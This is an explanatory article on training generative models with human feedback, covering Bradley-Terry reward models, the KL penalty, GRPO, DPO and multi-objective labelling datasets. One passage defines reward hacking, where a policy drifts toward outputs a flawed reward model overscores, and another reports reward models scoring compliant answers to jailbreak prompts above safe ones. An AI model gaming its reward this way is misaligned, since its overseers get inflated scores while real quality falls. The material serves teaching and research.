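# Multi-objective reward models: training a generative model on separate judgments of fidelity, harm and preference

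## How human judgments are used to train a generative model

A generative model produces new text, images or other material after training on many examples. A model trained only on examples imitates the bad ones as well as the good. Developers therefore add a later stage in which people judge the model's outputs and those judgments guide further training. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the method for language models. In the simplest form of RLHF, a rater compares two outputs and records which is better. A multi-objective reward model gives a separate score for each of several judgments, such as how well made an image is, how closely it follows the request and how harmful it is.

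The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The generative model is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A *reward model* is a second model, trained on human judgments, that scores outputs. This section starts with the single-score pipeline because the multi-objective methods all modify it.

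### One prompt through the pipeline

An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt, such as "a woman playing the violin on a bridge at night", produces a different picture each time. A rater might see two of these pictures side by side and choose image A, where the violinist's hands look right, over image B, where her bow hand has six fingers. The record of the prompt and the rater's choice is called a *preference label*. It doesn't include why the rater chose A or how strongly they preferred it, which is a serious limitation.

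Training the policy takes far more scores than raters could supply, so developers fit a reward model to a collection of preference labels and use it to score outputs that no person has seen. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that this lets RLHF draw on large amounts of unlabeled data. To build their own reward model for text, they start from a pre-trained language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a number. For images, one widely used reward model is PickScore, which its developers trained on a large set of human comparisons between pictures generated from the same prompt.

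In the last step, the policy generates new outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Raters take no part in this step, so the policy also learns the reward model's errors.

### From picks to scores

A rater supplies a choice between two outputs, but the policy's training requires a number for each one. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

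P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of output A. If A, the violin picture, scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. The model predicts that raters will pick A about 82% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were equal.

Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the raters' choices. The loss for one label is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The correction for each pair is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater rejected, so confident mistakes change the scores most and pairs that the model already orders correctly hardly change them.

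This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5, and adding any constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the loss. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the labels give no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the Bradley-Terry model as an assumption that people's choices depend on a single unknown score for each output. This assumption can be checked. If raters prefer image A to image B 82% of the time and B to image C 82% of the time, each pair differs in score by about 1.5. A and C then differ by about 3, so raters should prefer A to C about 95% of the time. The model cannot represent raters who prefer A to B for its hands, B to C for its lighting, and C to A for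 its bridge.

### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to make the policy's average score as high as possible. Developers almost always add a second term:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is an output that the policy produced for it. The first term raises the probability of outputs that score well. The second, the *KL penalty*, discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model, which is the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the outputs that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. An output that has become twice as probable contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The developer chooses the number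 β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring output for each prompt. With it, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), a standard result that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for language models. Suppose, unrealistically, that the generator can make only two pictures, A and B, and starts out producing each half the time. With β = 1, the trained policy produces A 82% of the time. With β = 0.5 the share rises to 95%, and with β = 5 it is only 57%. An output that the starting model produced a thousand times less often than another must score 6.9 × β higher to become equally likely, and an output that the starting model could never produce stays impossible.

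The reward model is reliable only on outputs like those the raters compared. Its scores for very different outputs are guesses, and a generative model trained to raise its score will drift toward outputs whose scores happen to be too high. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises because of the reward model's errors while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

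Experiments on image generators support using the KL penalty. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with and without it. Without the penalty, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. They also report that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early. With a suitable β, the policy could match the high reward of the penalty-free version and keep its image quality, though training took longer.

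### Three ways to use the judgments

*Best-of-n selection* leaves the policy as it is. The generator makes n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the violin prompt yields four images with scores of 2.0 (A), 0.5 (B), 1.0 (C) and 0.5 (D), best-of-4 returns A. Developers can do this each time a user makes a request, or collect the winners and train the policy on them. Selection also shifts the distribution of outputs, and Zhang and colleagues measure the shift with the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among four images gives a KL of about 0.64, but to reach a KL of 5 they had to draw 405 answers for every prompt. The method is simple and robust, but the number of outputs it needs rises steeply as the distribution moves further from the starting model.

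*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, changes the policy itself. Algorithms of this family compute an *advantage* for each output, meaning how much better it scored than some baseline, and then raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower the rest. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually obtains the baseline from an additional network that learns to predict scores. GRPO does without that network. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and uses their own average, as Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

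advantage of output i = (score of i − group average) / group standard deviation

The scores of the four violin images average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Image A gets an advantage of +1.63, C gets 0, and B and D get −0.82 each. The update makes A more probable and B and D less probable, and leaves C's probability about the same. If all four images had scored the same, the group would have provided no training signal, whatever that score was. GRPO borrows a safeguard from PPO: once an output's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when it was sampled, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Comparing images within a single prompt suits Bradley-Terry scores well, because subtracting the average removes any arbitrary constant added to every score for that prompt.

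*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy given above and turns it around. If the new probability is proportional to the old probability times e^(r/β), then the score must equal β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the constant cancel, and what remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the preference labels:

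loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio of the chosen output − log-ratio of the rejected output])

Each log-ratio is the logarithm of the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, and that β = 1. The difference between the log-ratios is log 4, so the policy implies an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. Developers can train with this loss much as they would with any labeled dataset, without scoring or sampling outputs during training. But basic DPO learns only from pairs that raters have already compared, while GRPO keeps drawing new outputs from the policy as it changes. Liu and colleagues found that their GRPO method beat DPO by a large margin on image generation, including versions of DPO that drew fresh samples.

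### Image generators that remove noise in steps

A language model writes an answer piece by piece and attaches a probability to each piece, so the probability of the whole answer is easy to compute. Most image generators are instead *diffusion models*, which learn to remove random noise that their developers have gradually added to pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as moving from coarse structure to fine detail. It writes the training objective just as for text, with the KL penalty measured from the pre-trained generator. This objective is harder to apply to diffusion models because a reward model such as PickScore judges a finished picture, which the network takes dozens of steps to produce.

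Training can treat the removal of noise as a chain of decisions. At each step, the generator uses the prompt, the step number and the partly cleaned image to choose the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the result. In the GRPO version, the generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt. The algorithm computes each picture's advantage from the final scores and applies that same number to every step that led to the picture. If violin picture A scored well above average, all of its steps become more probable, including any that did not improve the hands.

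This requires a probability for each step, which many recent generators do not supply. They use *flow matching*, in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to image and the generator follows it without any randomness. The same starting noise always gives the same image, so the algorithm can explore only by changing that noise. The probability of an output also becomes hard to compute, as Nahim and colleagues note. To solve this, Liu and colleagues add a controlled amount of noise at every step and correct the direction of travel so that the distribution of images at each stage stays the same. Each step then follows a bell curve with a known center, so its probability is easy to calculate. The KL penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the directions given by the trained and starting networks, is also easy to calculate.

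Generating training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 also saves computation. The rougher pictures are good enough to rank, and the trained model still runs at 40 steps when people use it. In one test, the reward came from an automatic check of whether an image contained the right objects, in the right number, color and position, and the generator's accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. With a second automatic check, on prompts that asked for a sign with particular words on it, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Because software can verify both criteria, these results show how well the training method works when the score is nearly right, which is not assured when the reward is learned from human choices.

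### More than one score

So far, a single number has represented everything a rater might care about. Zhang and colleagues observe that one reward signal often fails to capture all the aspects people judge in an answer, such as correctness, coherence and length. The alternative is for a model to score each aspect separately. An *objective* is one such aspect, for instance fidelity or harmlessness.

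Separate scores create a problem that a single score hides. For example, a developer might train four versions of the violin generator and measure the average fidelity and harmlessness of each over many prompts, on scales where 10 is best.

| Policy | Fidelity | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 4 | 9 |
| S | 6 | 6 |

Policy S is worse than Q on both objectives, so nobody who cares about them has a reason to choose S. Choosing among P, Q and R involves a trade-off, because moving from any one of them to another improves one objective and worsens the other. If the developer can attain only these four policies, then P, Q and R make up the *Pareto front*, the set of attainable results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

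To choose among them or train toward one, the developer needs a *combination rule* (technically, a scalarization), which is a function that turns several scores into one. A plain average gives Q the highest score, 7. A weighted average that counts fidelity four times as much as harmlessness favors P, with 7.8, and the reverse weighting favors R, with 8.0. A rule that takes the lower of the two scores also favors Q. The developer cannot tell from the table which rule is right. Whether a weighted average can reach every point on a front depends on the front's shape.

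The choice of a rule for combining the scores also cannot be left until after training, because training a single policy requires a single signal. Best-of-n requires a ranking of the candidates, GRPO requires one advantage for each output, and DPO requires a preferred output in each pair.

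## What a single preference label leaves out

A rater who picks one of two outputs has to weigh everything about both, so a preference label already mixes several judgments before a reward model is trained on it. The label records only the rater's choice, whereas a developer who combines separate scores with a formula has a record of how they were combined. One early image dataset shows this process because its raters wrote down their separate judgments before making an overall choice.

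### How ImageReward collected its labels

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a general-purpose reward model for pictures generated from text in *ImageReward*. They selected 10,000 prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts, each with four to nine generated pictures. An annotation company supplied the raters, who had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers, and inspectors checked every annotation. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairwise comparisons.

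Raters first scored each picture on its own from 1 to 7 for overall quality, *prompt faithfulness* (how fully it contains what the prompt asked for) and fidelity. The instructions give examples of fidelity, such as Spider-Man having two legs and a unicorn having one horn. Raters also ticked boxes for problems, including malformed bodies, blur, sexual or violent content, and anything that caused them psychological discomfort. They then sorted all the pictures for the prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two pictures in a slot. The system rejected any ranking that contradicted their earlier scores.

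The reward model learned only from the rankings. Xu and colleagues split each ranking into pairs (four pictures without ties give six pairs) and fitted the model's scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used the seven-point ratings and the tick-boxes to describe the data. According to the tick-boxes, about 21% of the pictures had body errors, while the next most common problem, repeated objects, affected about 3%. A developer trying to fix hands would want the body-error rate for every new version of the generator, which a single reward score can't provide.

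### The exchange rate in the instructions

The qualities often conflict, so the instructions include rules for ranking the pictures. For most prompts, fidelity and harmlessness outrank prompt faithfulness. However, a picture that clearly matches the prompt better ranks higher if it falls only slightly short on fidelity and harmlessness and avoids sensitive content. If two pictures match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm users ranks lower, and the two tie if the rater can't tell which that is. Repeated objects count as a milder fault than other fidelity errors.

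These rules determine how much one quality counts against another. Suppose one picture scores 6 for fidelity and 4 for prompt faithfulness, while another scores 4 and 6. Under the general rule, raters prefer the first picture. If a company told its raters to put the prompt first, they would prefer the second, and neither set of labels would show the reason for the difference.

Training then builds the rate into the reward model. If raters behave as though one point of fidelity were worth two points of prompt faithfulness, the fitted score might look like this:

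r = 0.8 × fidelity + 0.4 × prompt faithfulness

A picture with fidelity 3 and prompt faithfulness 4 scores 4.0, and so does a picture with fidelity 4 and prompt faithfulness 2. A developer who later decides to weight the two qualities equally would prefer the first picture, whose ratings add up to 7 instead of 6, but the combined scores don't distinguish the two. The developer would have to collect new labels or go back to the separate ratings, if they were kept.

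Written rules also leave much to each rater's judgment. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two of the ImageReward raters agreed about which picture was better 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some of this disagreement concerns pictures of nearly equal quality, but the rules also don't cover some choices, such as one between fidelity and harmlessness. For hard cases, the instructions tell raters to use their best judgment and ask which picture they would rather receive from an AI painter.

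### Two pairs with the same label

The invented scores below are for two pairs of images, on scales where 7 is best. Images A and B show the violinist on the bridge, and B has the six-fingered hand. Images C and D show a fight outside a bar. C has clumsy anatomy and no blood, while D is sharp, well drawn and gruesome. All four match their prompts.

| Image | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Rater's choice |
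|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | preferred to B |
| B | 3 | 7 | |
| C | 3 | 6 | preferred to D |
| D | 6 | 2 | |

For both pairs, the preference label records only that the first image beat the second. The winner scores three points higher on fidelity in the violin pair but three points lower in the fight pair, where the rater chose C because of the harm in D. A reward model can learn the right explanation if it sees enough varied pairs, but it could instead learn that crisp detail is a fault in pictures of crowds and streets. Separate labels would remove this ambiguity, because the fight pair would count as evidence for D on fidelity and for C on harmlessness.

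The label also omits the strength of the preference. If two violin pictures differ only in that one has slightly warmer light, and the rater picks that one, the label is the same as for the six-fingered hand. Many votes on the same pair would help, since a larger majority implies a larger gap in scores, but ImageReward had a single rater for each prompt. Even with many votes, the size of a majority measures how consistently people prefer one output, which can differ from how much they care. For example, nearly everyone might prefer the warmer light even if hardly anyone would mind losing it.

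A preference label also omits how good or bad the pictures are in absolute terms. If D is compared with an even more gruesome picture, D wins, and the label looks like one for a choice between two harmless landscapes. The Bradley-Terry score can't recover the absolute level, since its zero point is arbitrary. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most comparison schemes don't let raters answer "neither of these is good". They note that this may be a particular problem for judging harm. ImageReward's tick-boxes did record when both pictures in a pair were violent, but the loss function never used that information.

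### Ratings and comparisons disagree

A rating from 1 to 7 records both strength and level, and developers could derive preferences from such ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether preferences derived this way match those collected by direct comparison. They took 500 pairs of answers written by a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time, and another group of 13 compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied.

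The two methods agreed on only 41% of the pairs. The headline figure of roughly 60% disagreement includes cases in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which made up 45% of all pairs. In another 14%, the methods reversed each other, with the ratings favoring one answer and the comparison favoring the other. These reversals made up about a third of the pairs where both methods named a winner.

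Different people did the ratings and the comparisons, so part of the gap must come from ordinary disagreement between raters. That can't explain all of it, because when GPT-3.5-Turbo did both jobs on 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons agreed only 42% of the time, with reversals in 9% of cases. The answers in conflicting pairs also had closer ratings, so the choice between rating and comparing matters most when two answers are close.

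Written explanations from a smaller group of raters suggest how the rating format changes their judgments. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of requirements, and neither answer met them all. When raters compared the answers directly, two of three chose the livelier one, and one of those two called the other boring. Raters who saw the answers one at a time checked them against the requirements and gave the livelier one a 2 and the other a 4. Both groups had the same quality guidelines. Seeing the answers together seems to have shifted raters' attention from the instructions to the differences between the answers.

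The choice of label format affects the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the rating-trained model gained slightly more, 5.0 points compared with 4.3. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of label may therefore overestimate the improvement.

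### Who chose, and under what instruction

A preference label also leaves out who made the choice and what question they were answering. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In its example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and the developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

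Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, the low-income users, gain 10. The information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units to the average user, but 80% of the votes go against it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 below the alternative. If the low-income users gained only 1 unit, the votes would be the same, but the average would be −0.6 and leaving the grant out would be the better policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method of learning from them can always rank the alternatives correctly by average value.

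They also show that if every pair of outputs is compared equally often, the usual method ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an output beats the others. This ranking can contradict the majority. For example, 100 raters might rank three images, with 50 choosing the order A, B, C, five choosing A, C, B, and 45 choosing B, C, A. A beats each of the other images by 55 votes to 45, so its average share is 55%. B loses to A but beats C by 95 to 5, so its average share is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first. It would have put A first if the developer had left out C, so the weak images in a dataset can affect which of the good ones ranks highest.

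The instruction given to raters can also be hidden context. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains pairs of chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in about half the pairs and the less harmful one in the rest. Developers who merge the halves lose track of which instruction each label reflects. To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the mixture. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, where one answer was safe and the other complied.

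| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because an answer that complies with a dangerous request is often the more helpful one. The harmlessness model almost never did this, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. These figures come from scoring ready-made answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with each reward model.

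Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without knowing which question each rater had answered. Their reward model gives every answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, and the range widens where the labels conflict. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the mixture. Ranking answers by the low end of their range, which penalizes disputed answers, cut the rate of harmful choices to 13% in the best case, with helpfulness accuracy at 66%. They note that a developer could instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them, but only if someone had recorded which question each rater was answering.

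### Recovering the reasons afterwards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used votes between pairs of answers in seven text datasets to work out what the voters cared about. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small network then learned to describe each difference with about four features from a set of 32, and a language model gave each feature a plain description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. The features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing.

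The two datasets reward opposite behavior. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In many of these cases, the refusal was correct and the winning answer contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets, as many do, trains the reward model on contradictory labels for the same behavior.

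A reward model trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing scores 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of this preference and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that a limited number of votes on refusals caused much of the drop in safety.

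In a different dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The raters seem to have rejected these answers for wandering off topic, since the prompts had little to do with sustainability. Hostility to the subject seems an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political center or left. A reward model trained only on the votes could easily pick up the wrong reason, and may learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. The dataset also identifies its raters, which made it possible to check for differences between them. Bulleted lists beat paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a single score hides this minority.

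*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed list of 13 factors. It scores each factor by counting the pairs in which the preferred answer has more of that factor, subtracting the pairs in which it has less, and dividing by the total. In summaries of Reddit posts, people cared most about keeping the intent and formality of the original (scores of about 0.6 each) and mildly disliked new words (−0.17). *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from the votes and has AI raters test them. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, and that the older method missed the votes against refusals.

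All these methods find correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause the choices. No analysis can separate two qualities that always appear together. If every nonviolent picture in a dataset were also the blurrier of its pair, the votes would fit a dislike of violence and a preference for blur equally well. It would have been easier to ask the raters for their reasons when they voted.

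### The case for simple comparisons

Asking raters for more detail costs money, and comparisons have advantages. A person can say which of two violin pictures looks better without training or agreement with other raters on what separates a 5 from a 6. Raters use scales differently. In the ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected, people gave a large share of answers the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave that score to fewer than 5%. Ratings can also hide small differences that a comparison would reveal. In that study, ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct comparisons.

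Comparisons are also easy to gather in bulk. PickScore's training set had 583,747 of them, over four times as many as ImageReward's, because its creators collected clicks from people using an online image generator. A popular product could collect millions this way. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the reward model trained on these cheaper votes did nearly as well. PickScore matched 62.8% of their raters' choices, and ImageReward matched 65.1%. When each model picked the best of 64 pictures for real users' prompts, people preferred PickScore's pick to the unaided generator's picture 72% of the time and ImageReward's pick 73% of the time. The raters in these tests followed ImageReward's own ranking rules, which probably helped ImageReward. Both models learned from overall choices, so these results don't show whether separate labels would have worked better. Developers can also train a reward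 model on both kinds of label.

### When one label is enough

If every picture in a dataset is harmless and matches its prompt, and the raters look only at fidelity, then a preference label is a fidelity label, and asking for separate judgments would waste the raters' time. A single label also suits a developer who is happy with how the instructions weigh the criteria against each other and doesn't plan to change those weights.

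Some disagreement between raters does little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons recover the order of outputs by average value if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent for each output and has the same distribution for all of them. That assumption is reasonable for raters who are tired or in a hurry, but it fits poorly when raters disagree more about some pictures than others. A gruesome picture may horrify some people and leave others unmoved, while the same people would hardly differ about a bowl of fruit.

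Whether comparisons are enough also depends on how the developer will use the score. Best-of-n selection needs only a ranking of the outputs for one prompt, which comparisons can supply. But to enforce a limit of one violent picture in a thousand, the developer needs each picture judged on its own, and comparisons between pairs don't provide that, however many are collected.

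## Choosing the objectives and collecting labels for each

A developer who wants separate labels has to decide which qualities to judge, how to word the question about each, who will answer, and what scale they will use. The order matters because changing the scale can't fix a question that mixes two qualities.

### Which qualities to separate

A quality is worth labeling separately if it varies between outputs and can't be inferred from the other labels. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked raters to score 21,362 chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so the two labels were nearly redundant. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so it did little to distinguish one answer from another. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so a developer could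 use that label to favor shorter answers without favoring less helpful ones.

Weaker language models wrote the answers in the first version of the dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023). In that version, helpfulness correlated more strongly with coherence than in the second version (0.63 against 0.50) and less strongly with correctness (0.85 against 0.94). A list of objectives therefore goes out of date as policies improve. Even when two labels correlate at 0.94, a developer may still need both to find the few answers that read well but are wrong.

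Objectives can also be split too finely. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) sorted harmful chatbot answers into 19 categories, such as violence and animal abuse. They found that finer categories were harder to keep distinct. Economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, had a correlation of 0.55.

In *Hummer*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much the objectives in a dataset conflict. They train a reward model on all the objectives, make a copy for each one and train each copy further on that objective alone. Then they record how much each copy's accuracy falls on the other objectives, square the falls and average them. If extra training on helpfulness leaves accuracy on honesty unchanged and cuts accuracy on harmlessness by 6 points, that copy contributes (0 + 36) / 2 = 18. They also used GPT-4 to build a dataset whose objectives conflict little, and report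 that existing datasets score 8 to 10 times higher. The measure is useful for finding objectives that overlap because they are vaguely worded. But a high score is a poor reason to drop an objective, because the conflict between answering a dangerous request and refusing it exists whether or not the dataset includes it.

### Fidelity needs more than one question

The picture of the violinist on the bridge can go wrong in several ways. Her bow hand may have six fingers. Her skin may look like plastic, which is a fault if the prompt asked for a photograph. Or the picture may be otherwise flawless but show a guitar instead of a violin. A rater who is told only to "rate the fidelity" has to guess which of these faults count.

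*Malformed parts* are the easiest to define. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, gave raters a list that includes distorted faces, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects and misspelled lettering. Nearly every entry has the exception "unless specified in the text caption", so a six-fingered alien is correct if the user asked for one. *Realism* is a separate objective, because a cartoon violinist can have perfect hands without looking realistic. It applies only when the prompt calls for a realistic picture.

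*Prompt faithfulness* covers missing objects and wrong colors, actions, numbers or positions. A test by Liang and colleagues suggests that it can differ widely from plausibility, meaning the absence of malformed or implausible content. On about 1,000 images, PickScore's overall score had a correlation of 0.35 with raters' scores for prompt faithfulness and 0.01 with their scores for plausibility. PickScore's scores aren't strictly comparable across prompts, but that problem affects both figures. The score would have been almost no help to a developer trying to reduce malformed hands.

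For text, the nearest equivalent of fidelity is *factual support*. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave raters reference passages along with each answer and asked them to mark any statement that the passages contradicted or did not support. A true statement therefore counts as an error if it is missing from the passages. They asked separately about irrelevant text and missing information. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitude, and the model gives the fluent, relevant but false answer that it takes longer.

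Published questions often combine separate judgments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, defined "detail quality" to include the texture of hair, distorted limbs and overall blur, so a low score could mean a problem with any of the three.

In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) used GPT-4 Vision, an AI model that accepts images, to score pictures for the VisionPrefer dataset. Their top fidelity rating requires an image to be "beautiful" as well as free of errors, so an accurate but ugly picture can't receive it. GPT-4 Vision also mixed the criteria in its written reasons. For a toy giraffe that was supposed to dance in a ballet skirt, it justified the fidelity score partly by saying that the skirt was the wrong kind, which is a fault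 of prompt faithfulness. Its reason for the harmlessness score described the same toy as dancing in a ballet skirt.

A small trial before the main collection can show whether raters are confusing two qualities. The developer gives them some pictures that are deliberately good on one quality and bad on another, such as a flawless picture of a guitar for a prompt that asked for a violin. If the fidelity score falls along with the faithfulness score, the raters' instructions need clearer wording.

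### What each label format records

The same question can produce different kinds of labels.

| Format | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one output | The level of the quality and, roughly, the gap between outputs | Small differences; raters also use scales differently |
| Comparison on one objective | Which output is better on that objective | The level and the size of the gap |
| Marked regions or words | The place and type of each fault | Faults with no location, and overall appeal |
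| AI-judged labels | Any of the above | Whatever the AI overlooks, across the whole dataset |

In HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer. Each person rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep the two scores in proportion. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the gain came from clearer guidelines, for instance on how to rate an answer when the prompt is unclear. But Wang and colleagues also removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and where they had collected five ratings, they kept the three that agreed best. A final filter on disagreement raised agreement to 0.79. In total, they discarded about half of the annotations.

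This selection is reasonable for correctness, where a disagreement often means someone made a mistake. The resulting labels were also good for training a reward model. On a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF dataset scored 73.9%. HelpSteer2's answers came from newer models, so careful rating may not explain the whole difference. For taste or harm, the same filter would remove real differences of opinion. All the raters for the first HelpSteer dataset lived in the United States, and its creators warn that their views of helpfulness may not hold elsewhere.

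The dataset behind the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, a reward model for images, contains 918,315 pairs of images. Three people rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, prompt faithfulness and overall quality. They were not asked about harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then reduced every pair of ratings to a win, a tie or a loss, which discards how strongly a person preferred one image and how highly they rated each. A developer who collects ratings this way should keep the originals.

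In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, raters compared pairs of chatbot answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The dataset also includes single overall comparisons. Ji and colleagues trained three small language models with each kind of label and compared the results with the original models. The models trained on separate labels did better on both qualities every time. One model beat the original on harmlessness in 94.0% of cases when trained on separate labels and 88.6% when trained on overall ones. Some of the gain may come from the training algorithm, because the runs with separate labels used a different one that limits harm while maximizing helpfulness.

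**Marked regions.** In Rich Human Feedback, three raters examined each of 18,000 images. They clicked on every malformed or mismatched spot, selected the words in the prompt that the image got wrong, and then gave scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, prompt faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. Clicking is faster than drawing a box, and each click marks a circle with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The 27 trained raters spent about 3,000 hours in total, or roughly 10 minutes per image. For about 85% of the images, the three raters' scores fell within one point of each other.

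Developers can use raters' marks on an image and its prompt to see what to fix. Liang and colleagues used predicted marks to regenerate only the faulty part of an image. But raters marked hands and faces more often than they needed to, partly because people look there first. When the generator left out an object, raters could only mark its name in the prompt because there was nowhere in the image to click.

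*Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes a newer dataset in the same format with far more raters. Over 150,000 people contributed 1.5 million annotations, about ten each, which leaves little opportunity to train them.

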